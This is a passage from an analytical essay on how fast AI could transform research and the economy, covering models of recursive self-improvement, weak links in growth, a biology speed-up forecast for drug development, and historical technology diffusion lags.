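The growth rate is this divided by A, or c · A^(λ−β). Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes

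q = 2^(β−λ)

times as long as the last. If β is 1, returns to research are equal to λ, and q is 2^(1−returns). When the first doubling takes one year, the time for ten doublings is

1 + q + q² + … + q⁹ = (1 − q¹⁰)/(1 − q)

or simply ten years if q is 1.

| Returns to research | q | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
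| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

If returns are above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. At returns of 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years, so it must stop applying before then. If returns are below 1, progress slows down even though machines do all the work. Good's intelligence explosion therefore doesn't happen if research gets harder fast enough.

It would take a while to find out which case applies, because three doublings take 2.6 years at returns of 1.2 and 3.5 years at 0.8, a difference that a new computing cluster or a bad year could easily produce. The timing also depends on β, since a lower value makes the speed-up gentler. At returns of 1.2, ten doublings take 7.5 years if β is 0.5 instead of 1.

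Returns to chip research were far above 1, but Moore's law never led to runaway growth because better chips didn't increase the number of chip researchers in the same proportion. The calculation for AI depends on the assumption that better AI would increase the AI research workforce proportionally.

### Feedback loops in AI research

People still do much of AI research, and a more efficient algorithm doesn't automatically make a better researcher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to allow for this. It defines algorithmic efficiency by the computation needed to train a model to a given level. Developers in 2026 needed only 1/700 of the computation used in 2019 to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year.

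In their model, efficiency affects later research through two feedback loops. One is the direct effect already in Jones's model, where past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier. In the other, which they call the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. They measure each link in a loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities.

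They ask when this produces a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. After some rearrangement, the condition is

returns to research × E₁ × E₂ > 1

where E₁ is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability and E₂ the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. In the earlier example, research effort grew in proportion to efficiency. That makes E₁ × E₂ equal to 1, and returns above 1 are then enough.

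Progress can be very fast even if the condition fails. AI companies keep adding researchers and computers, and progress can speed up if they add them faster. The condition concerns what would happen if those additions stopped. It could also fail under full automation. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help. Even if he is right, each successor could take longer to build than the one before.

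Cunningham and colleagues also consider a financial feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. This could make progress accelerate when the core loop alone is too weak. But it works more slowly, and outside investors currently fund much of the laboratories' spending, so growth depends on investors' expectations as well as on sales.

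### Estimating the strength of the loop

To quantify the condition, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. Their calculation has four steps.

1. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year. The staff of leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold, so research effort has also grown about threefold. Returns to research are then ln 3/ln 3, or 1.
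2. Across past models, a rise of 6.5 index points goes with a 2.7-fold increase in training computation. If better algorithms are equivalent to more computation, one point requires about 15% more efficiency.
3. At returns of 1, getting 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each extra index point makes AI research more than 15% more productive.
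4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4/16, or about 9% a point.

The estimate is 9% and the requirement is 15%, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, Claude would have had to make the staff about 12 times as productive.

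Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its result depends heavily on the first step. Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have improved, partly because companies have published little since 2024 about the computation behind their models. The next table shows the results for other estimates of this speed that Cunningham and colleagues cite, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

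| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per index point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

On the tenfold estimate, which covers every stage of training, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would already be enough. But research effort may have grown more than threefold a year recently, because the laboratories now run large numbers of AI agents. Faster growth in effort means lower returns, and if effort also grew tenfold, returns would be back at 1.

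The fourth step is just as uncertain. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and AI has probably become more useful to researchers with each generation. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17% a point, above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to people's work, and research needs computers for experiments too. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive increases research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.

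Another method does not rely on surveys. A more capable AI system can do the work of several copies of a weaker one, and older estimates suggest that a gain of one index point is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems, which no laboratory publishes. For one point to raise total effort by 15%, that share would have to be at least half of the budget under the 30% estimate and nearly all of it under the 15% estimate.

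OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing used for running AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a fraction can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start of that period. It could now be anything from a few per cent to most of the total, and the forecast depends heavily on where in that range it falls.

### What laboratories can observe directly

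Anthropic has published other signs that AI is contributing more to its research. In *When AI builds itself*, it reported that the number of lines of code its engineers merged each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Its models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

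Neither figure can be used directly in the condition for acceleration. Eight times as many lines of code may contain much less than eight times as many useful ideas, especially if AI makes long programs easy to write. The share of decisions on which AI beats people, 64%, doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Developers in METR's earlier randomised trial misjudged even whether AI was making them faster or slower, so all such reports need checking against the work people complete. Cunningham and colleagues would like trials that measure the benefit of each additional step in capability.

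Tests of AI agents working alone give mixed results. According to the companies' own reports, recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to work on a problem with a measurable target, such as making a program run faster. The models still fail to solve most complex debugging problems.

A METR study from July 2026 tested what AI agents achieve with more money to spend on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that a community of programmers had already spent a long time optimising. Human work on it cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. An AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars, further spending brought almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where agents quickly take the ones within reach but people remain better at getting the higher ones. The cost curve for agents comes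 from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence, but it does show how AI could produce a burst of improvements without a lasting acceleration. More capable models can find harder improvements, so a forecaster has to judge whether models will improve faster than the easy discoveries run out.

Even a large supply of new algorithms might be of limited use without more computing power. There is evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped mostly when developers trained larger models. In the extreme case, capability would stop rising soon after training computation stops growing, however good the algorithms become. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. If computing power had been fixed, they would have looked for other kinds of algorithms, and AI systems doing research could do the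 same. This is plausible but untested, since nobody has yet run AI research for years on a fixed supply of computers.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

The core loop needs AI to get better only at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are valuable in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improve at their old pace or more slowly.

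They consider an acceleration limited to work that is easy to check more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. A computer can easily check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so an AI system can try thousands of variations and learn from the results. It may take years to find out whether a business plan was wise, and the data may never be good enough to tell. An acceleration might therefore solve old problems in mathematics while progress stays slow in work that is harder to judge.

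The acceleration could also be short. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage eventually needs no computation, the process is only twice as efficient. Gains are also limited when a method is already near its limit. For example, software that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short acceleration a growth spurt. In the index, the start of a spurt would look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration.

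Narrow progress could spread to other kinds of work. An AI system trying to improve its test scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while people use it, and either would help with almost any job. But a forecaster who expects AI to soon outperform researchers at optimising algorithms still has to argue that such progress will spread before giving an early date for transformative change.

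## Slow steps that limit fast ones

Suppose AI does come to outperform people at most of the work that goes into new technology. The date of a transformation may still depend on the rest of the work. When a project consists of steps that people carry out one after another, and a share p of its present duration becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. Take a project of 100 days in which 90 days of work become 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to less than one, but the other ten remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs 9.2 times faster. If 99 of the 100 days become 100 times faster, the project takes two days and runs about 50 times faster.

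| Share of the time that gets faster | Speed-up of the whole if that share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If 90% of the work runs 100 times faster, the whole job runs about 9.2 times faster. Making that 90% instant would raise the overall speed-up only to 10, whereas extending the hundredfold gain to most of the remaining work would raise it to about 50. To predict how fast research will go, a forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the time is spent on thinking, as well as how fast a machine can think.

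### Substitution and weak links

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but firms and laboratories can usually adjust by using more of whatever has become cheaper and less of everything else. Economists measure how easily they can do this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that follows a 1% change in their relative price. A delivery company can't replace missing drivers by buying more vans, so the elasticity between vans and drivers is close to zero. A power station that burns either oil or gas can switch between them, so the elasticity between those fuels is very high.

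If the elasticity is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one input is enough for unlimited output. If it is below 1, the scarce input keeps output finite, however plentiful the other is. Charles Jones, whose model of research the previous section used, calls such scarce inputs weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because record cold had made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

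Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Output would grow by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of the economy's spending that now goes on those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

| Tasks with unlimited productivity | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
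|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only 19%. At 0.75, it would more than triple output. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, but that isn't quite the same as substitution between tasks, so the right elasticity is uncertain.

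The 19% also assumes that people no longer needed for cognitive tasks would do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining work and were as productive as the people already doing it, that work would have 1.5 times the resources and output would rise by about 78%. This is too optimistic, since an accountant can't immediately become an electrician, but some of that gain would come as people retrained.

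Much of this work builds on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who treated AI as a further stage in a long process of automation. When machines take over a task and keep improving at it, what the task produces gets cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, people then spend a shrinking share of their income on it and a growing share on what machines still can't do. Growth comes to depend on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

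Computing fits this account. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. His May 2026 slides show that information technology earns only a few per cent of American value added. Average American income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while electrification, antibiotics and the internet spread. The economy may have needed all of those inventions just to keep growing at that rate.

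### How quickly growth could accelerate

To estimate what automation has contributed so far, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge which ones machines performed in each period. They concluded that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between then and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from handing more tasks to machines, because when machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the remaining tasks soon limit output.

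Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people for private business as a whole falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures in which automation speeds up the production of both goods and ideas. In the first, machines keep improving at their historical rate, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and the formula gives infinite income before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. A newer version in Charles Jones's slides reaches 13% growth by 2040.

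The faster simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the historical rate. If machines start improving that quickly only now, the simulation's dates should be several years later.

Whether growth eventually explodes and how soon it does so are separate questions. Jones and Tonetti answer the first with a measure of increasing returns, Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / G

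Here h is the yearly growth in people's productivity at their tasks, x is the yearly percentage fall in the share of tasks that people still do, and G is the growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The historical rates of 0.5% for h, 1.7% for x and 3% for G give a Φ of almost exactly 1. Using the computer industry's automation rate of 4% gives a Φ of about 2.

Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3 in the historical case, which is enough for an explosion. But in the simplest version of the model, the explosion comes after 1/((Φ − 1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate of income per person. With g at 2%, that is 167 years. Even at computer-industry rates it takes 23 years, and about 40 in the full simulation, because the last weak links take so long to automate.

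It would also be hard to tell in advance whether an economy will eventually automate everything. In the slower simulation, an economy that does and one that never automates its last 3% of tasks follow almost the same path for 75 years.

### Models in which growth explodes

Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, a 2023 review by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and GATE, a model that Epoch released in 2025, all take the possibility of much faster growth seriously. Their argument is that the supply of workers limits growth today, because when output doubles, people can build twice as many machines but the number of workers doesn't double. If AI and robots could do the workers' jobs, the economy could manufacture its own labour. Any number of workers can also use a new idea at once, so doubling the workforce, the machines and the stock of ideas more than doubles output. The extra output pays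 for more machines and research. GATE also links spending on computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, so growth helps to pay for further automation.

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that 5% of its capital wears out each year, and that its capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output. Investment then adds 8% to the capital stock each year, for a net gain of 3%. Suppose machines could do every task, so that output depended only on the number of machines and their productivity. If their productivity doubled, investment would add 16%, and capital would grow by 11% a year. After a second doubling it would grow by 27% a year, and after a third by 59%.

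This result requires that machines do every task, or that people can easily substitute something else for the tasks machines can't do. If even a few essential tasks still needed human workers, doubling the machines' productivity would not double output, and investment would rise by less. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines can do everything, so they disagree with the optimists largely about when the last important tasks will be automated. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner.

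Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes most of the gap between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. The long record of 2% growth gives the economists some support, but no earlier technology could do all the work of a person, so the record can't show what would happen if one did. A forecaster can take models of explosive growth seriously and still give a late date, as Erdil did in the 2023 debate.

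### A century of biology in ten years

Economic output is an incomplete measure of transformation. As Conversable Economist points out, gains in health might matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. Medicine is also where people who expect transformation early have described slow steps in the most detail.

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* (not the account of Kurzweil's ideas with the same title). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks what such a system could achieve in its first five to ten years.

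Amodei bases his answer on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. More intelligence helps with a task only until something else becomes the limit, just as an air force with no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. The limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic for anyone to predict, physical laws, and constraints from people, such as laws and habits. Particle physicists, for example, already have more theories than they can test, so greater intelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

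Amodei nevertheless thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also observes that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, frequently in small projects that nobody thought promising. He takes this as evidence that the field lacks talent more than money or laboratory time.

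From this he guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, similarly argues that AI could bring a century of progress in technology as a whole within a decade. Their argument starts from the idea that AI research labour could grow much faster than the number of human researchers, so it too depends on how much extra thinking helps when experiments remain slow.

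CRISPR is good evidence that a missing idea can delay a field for decades. But people chose this success as an example in hindsight, when the idea looks obvious. CRISPR also needed years of improvement before doctors could use it safely, and more thinking could have shortened only part of that work.

Chollet makes a more basic objection. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, he thinks of intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into results. That efficiency has an upper limit, so improvements matter less and less as a mind approaches it. Even if he is right, Amodei's forecast could still be correct, because it relies on the number and speed of the AI scientists as well as their intelligence.

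### What the tenfold claim requires

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a model. He divides research into tasks for people, which make up about two thirds of research spending, and tasks for machines, which make up the rest. He uses an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.5, close to the median he and a colleague had estimated across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study looked at how members of a research team substitute for one another, so it is indirect evidence about machines. The table shows how much faster research could go if machines became infinitely good at their tasks.

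| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 75% | 36 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers now do, however intelligent the machines are. If they take over 80%, they need to be about ten times as productive as today's machines. The table is based on the assumption that AI could also improve microscopes, centrifuges and buildings without limit. If AI can perform only half of the machine tasks, the first figure falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

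The model explains why AI might transform mathematics or software long before medicine. The AI system AlphaFold enormously improved one important task, predicting the shapes of proteins, but Jones argues that this alone has done little to speed up drug design as a whole. Amodei's reply is that he expects AI to do nearly everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out. AlphaFold can't test that claim, because it does only one of a biologist's many tasks.

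However, Benjamin Jones measures tasks by their cost, and spending more doesn't always make a task faster. A laboratory that saves money on analysis can run more animal experiments at once, but each experiment still takes months. Forecasting when patients will get a new drug therefore requires looking at the order of the steps as well as their cost.

### From discovery to an approved drug

The durations in the next table are round assumptions for an ordinary new drug. They add up to 12 years.

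| Stage | Assumed duration | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the disease and finding a molecule | 3 years | Analysis, and experiments on cells |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | How fast cells grow and animals respond |
| Trials on people | 6 years | Recruiting patients and waiting for results |
| Review by the regulator | 1 year | Judging the evidence |

If AI reduced the first stage to nothing, the drug would still take nine years, an overall speed-up of only a third. If review were also instant, it would take eight. Both figures overstate the time AI could save in the first stage, because that stage includes experiments that more thinking can't speed up. At eight years per drug, doctors could learn from at most one generation of new drugs in the decade after Amodei's AI arrives. His forecast therefore depends on shortening trials.

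Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size. A trial of a drug that is three times as effective needs about a ninth as many patients, so researchers can recruit them sooner. Regulators also have faster procedures for drugs with large benefits.

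His main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. If drugs took about a year from start to finish, researchers could fit several rounds of learning into five to ten years and work on many diseases at once.

The vaccines show that trials can go much faster than usual, but they had unusual advantages. The nine months do not include the years scientists had already spent on the mRNA technique, at first with little support. Infections were also so common that researchers could quickly compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia 20 years later has no such shortcut, however well the drug works. Amodei accepts that drugs against ageing pose this problem, and suggests that researchers will need reliable biological signs of ageing that change soon after treatment.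 Before relying on such a sign, researchers need to follow some people long enough to check whether it predicts a longer life.

Better thinking could also produce more drugs without making any single one arrive sooner. Suppose one candidate in ten now succeeds in trials, and AI chooses candidates so well that one in two does. The same number of trials would then yield five times as many drugs. Progress measured by new treatments per year would accelerate greatly, even though patients would wait as long as before for any particular treatment.

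### Ways around the slow steps

Amodei expects slow steps to hold AI back badly at first, but he expects AI to find ways around more and more of them. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or replace some experiments with simulations. They might also improve the trial system, although that depends partly on institutions. Amodei's view is a serious objection to all the calculations above, since each treats the slow part as fixed.

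Running experiments in parallel saves the most time when researchers already know which ones to run. Testing 1,000 molecules one at a time, at a month each, would take 83 years, but a laboratory with enough equipment could test them all in a month. If a project needs 20 month-long experiments and the design of each depends on the result of the last, it takes at least 20 months however many laboratories join in. A more intelligent researcher might need only ten experiments, which would halve the time. Amodei thinks many of biology's major discoveries are independent of one another, so researchers can work on them in parallel. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to wait for others.

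Simulating a drug's effects could remove the wait for trial results altogether. The best evidence for this is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures that once took careful laboratory work to determine. But its developers could train it on structures that scientists had already measured, and nobody has comparable data on how an untested drug affects every organ over several years. Researchers would have to check a simulation's predictions against real trials before doctors could trust it, so simulation would save little time for the first drugs but could save a great deal for later ones.

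Robots could run laboratories day and night and eventually build more laboratories and robots, as the explosive growth models require. Earlier attempts to automate physical work suggest how long that might take. Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 desert race showed that a car could drive itself over a long distance. AI engineers could write and revise the software much faster than people did, but they would still need an enormous amount of driving, on real roads or in simulations checked against real roads, to learn how a car behaves in rare situations.

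## Institutions and the spread of new technology

After engineers get a technology to work, other people still have to pay for it, permit it and reorganise their work around it. In 1998 the philosopher Max More used this point to argue against Vinge's forecast of a sudden Singularity. More was a leading transhumanist who looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, so he did not object to the goal, but he doubted two of Vinge's assumptions about speed.

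Max More disputed the claim that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence. He argued that such a machine might think very fast but would still have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues. He also pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and can divide a problem among a community of researchers, yet had not created anything smarter than themselves. He thought that enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

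More also doubted that a superintelligence would change everything within weeks of its creation, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. Physical changes would take time unless advanced robots or nanotechnology already existed. He expected a superintelligence to join the existing economy and speed it up somewhat, while working mostly at the pace of slower organisations. He gave the example of office computers, which businesses had used for decades, but which had visibly raised productivity only in the previous few years, as companies redesigned their work around them.

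More said that the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were, and that one or a few would make little difference. This point is weaker now, because a company that has trained one AI system can run huge numbers of copies. But he thought that even millions of very fast human-level minds would bring swift improvement without a sudden break. Whether he was right depends on how long institutions take to change. He gave no estimate, but economic historians have measured this for earlier technologies.

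### Electric motors in factories

Economists in the 1980s were puzzled that computers seemed to have done so little for productivity. The economic historian Paul David (1989) compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. In a shorter version of the argument, David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

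Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. In 1899, only 3% of American homes, and 8% of those in cities, had electric lighting. Around that time, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work.

Much of the delay in productivity gains from electricity came from factories built for steam. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran its whole production line from one huge engine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around it and connected them with belts that all ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the belts gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines on one floor in the order the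 work required, and stop one without stopping the others. But this meant putting up new buildings and retraining workers, and few owners wanted to scrap a steam factory that still worked. In David's account, productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first generating stations.

If AI becomes capable of most work in 2030 and the diffusion lag L is forty years, the transformation comes in 2070. With a lag of ten years, it comes in 2040. With a lag of one year, the longest Kokotajlo allowed in the 2023 debate, it comes in 2031. The forty-year figure overstates institutional inertia because it includes the time engineers needed to build power grids and make electricity cheap. Firms can also start reorganising before a capability is complete. A firm that began a ten-year reorganisation in 2023 would have three years left in 2030, if what it learned from chatbots also suits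 AI that works by itself.

### How long countries have taken

Electrification is only one case, and David chose it because it resembled the computer. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. The lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft.

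Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. In their model, use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and more gently later, so a steep curve is a sign of recent arrival. The lag they estimated is the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a country, which may come long before most people there use it.

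In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their results.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag across countries, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
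| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption has shortened by about 1.1% with each later year of invention, which halves it roughly every 62 years. Comin and Hobijn note in their draft that this acceleration began long before digital technology.

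The newest figures exaggerate how quickly new technology spreads. The data end in 2023, so no country could have a lag of more than 14 years for 4G. The mobile figures also count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. And each generation of mobile networks could rely on the masts, phone companies and customers of the one before. The figures for solar power and electric cars make the spread look too slow, because Fink and colleagues start counting from the first silicon solar cell and a General Motors prototype. For decades afterwards both technologies cost too much for most buyers, and much of that delay was due to technical difficulty.

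Extending the trend for rich countries to a technology invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives an adoption lag of ten years. The trend for poorer countries gives eight years, which would mean poorer countries now adopt new technologies before rich ones. That is implausible, so neither figure is a good forecast for AI.

People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release, so by this measure AI has already arrived. The remaining growth is in how much people use it, where the record of earlier technologies is less encouraging. Fink and colleagues estimate that poorer countries use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as rich ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for newer ones, but it has narrowed or disappeared for the mobile networks invented since.

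### What holds adoption back

Many technologies are of little use without other investments. Fink and colleagues point out that cars needed roads, filling stations and repair shops. An office that already has computers needs less new equipment to use AI, but a company may have to organize its records before an AI system can use them, and staff need to learn when to trust the results.

Redesigning work takes longer than buying a product, and fast technical progress can be a reason to delay the redesign. Suppose a firm can afford one reorganisation per decade. Reorganising now would save $1 million a year, or $10 million over the decade. If next year's AI would save $1.5 million a year, waiting until then would save $13.5 million over the remaining nine years. A manager who expects AI to keep improving may sensibly wait, even though the present system would pay for itself.

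Liability can affect how quickly AI is adopted where mistakes are expensive. A doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot can face a malpractice claim, and professional codes and medical device regulation add further checks. These rules don't stop doctors from using AI to transcribe their notes, but they make it risky to rely on AI for a diagnosis. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes than doctors would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't settle who pays when the system is wrong.

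Opposition can delay a technology that already works. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, because officials feared that criminals would use it. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Professionals who stand to lose work can cause similar delays if they have influence over licensing rules.

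Sometimes nearly everyone would gain from a change but nobody can make it alone. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks are enormous and obvious. An airport can't switch to a new system by itself, because its controllers handle the same aircraft as other airports and have to work with neighbouring control centres. Such delays are especially hard to forecast because a stalled reform may pass next year or in thirty years, whereas people learn new tools at a fairly predictable pace.

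### Four stages and their limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this history to AI. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society through the same slow process as earlier general-purpose technologies. The term doesn't imply a minor effect, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan divides the process into four stages.

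| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Learning to use the product, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software made to suit each user | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

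The stages also affect each other. Developers have already trained their models on most of the text on the internet, so Narayanan expects AI to learn increasingly from practical use. Slow adoption would then slow invention too, as it did for self-driving cars. He expects AI to transform society "over decades".

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more capable AI won't remove these limits, because many of them lie outside the AI systems. Even an AI that could improve itself by rewriting its own code couldn't change a hospital's legal duties that way. They don't expect AI progress to stop, and they told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 not to take that disappointment as support for their view.

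Suppose a new use of AI takes two years to become a reliable product, two more for people to learn to use it, and another six for organisations and laws to adapt. If better AI makes the product stage instant and halves the learning stage, the total falls from ten years to seven. Anyone who expects a total of about one year has to explain how AI would also shorten the six years of adaptation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to test against specific dates. When asked about 2027, they said the world would look much as it did in 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think people and governments can still choose between very different futures. That position is reasonable for advising governments, but it gives forecasters little more than a timescale of "decades".

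### The case for fast deployment

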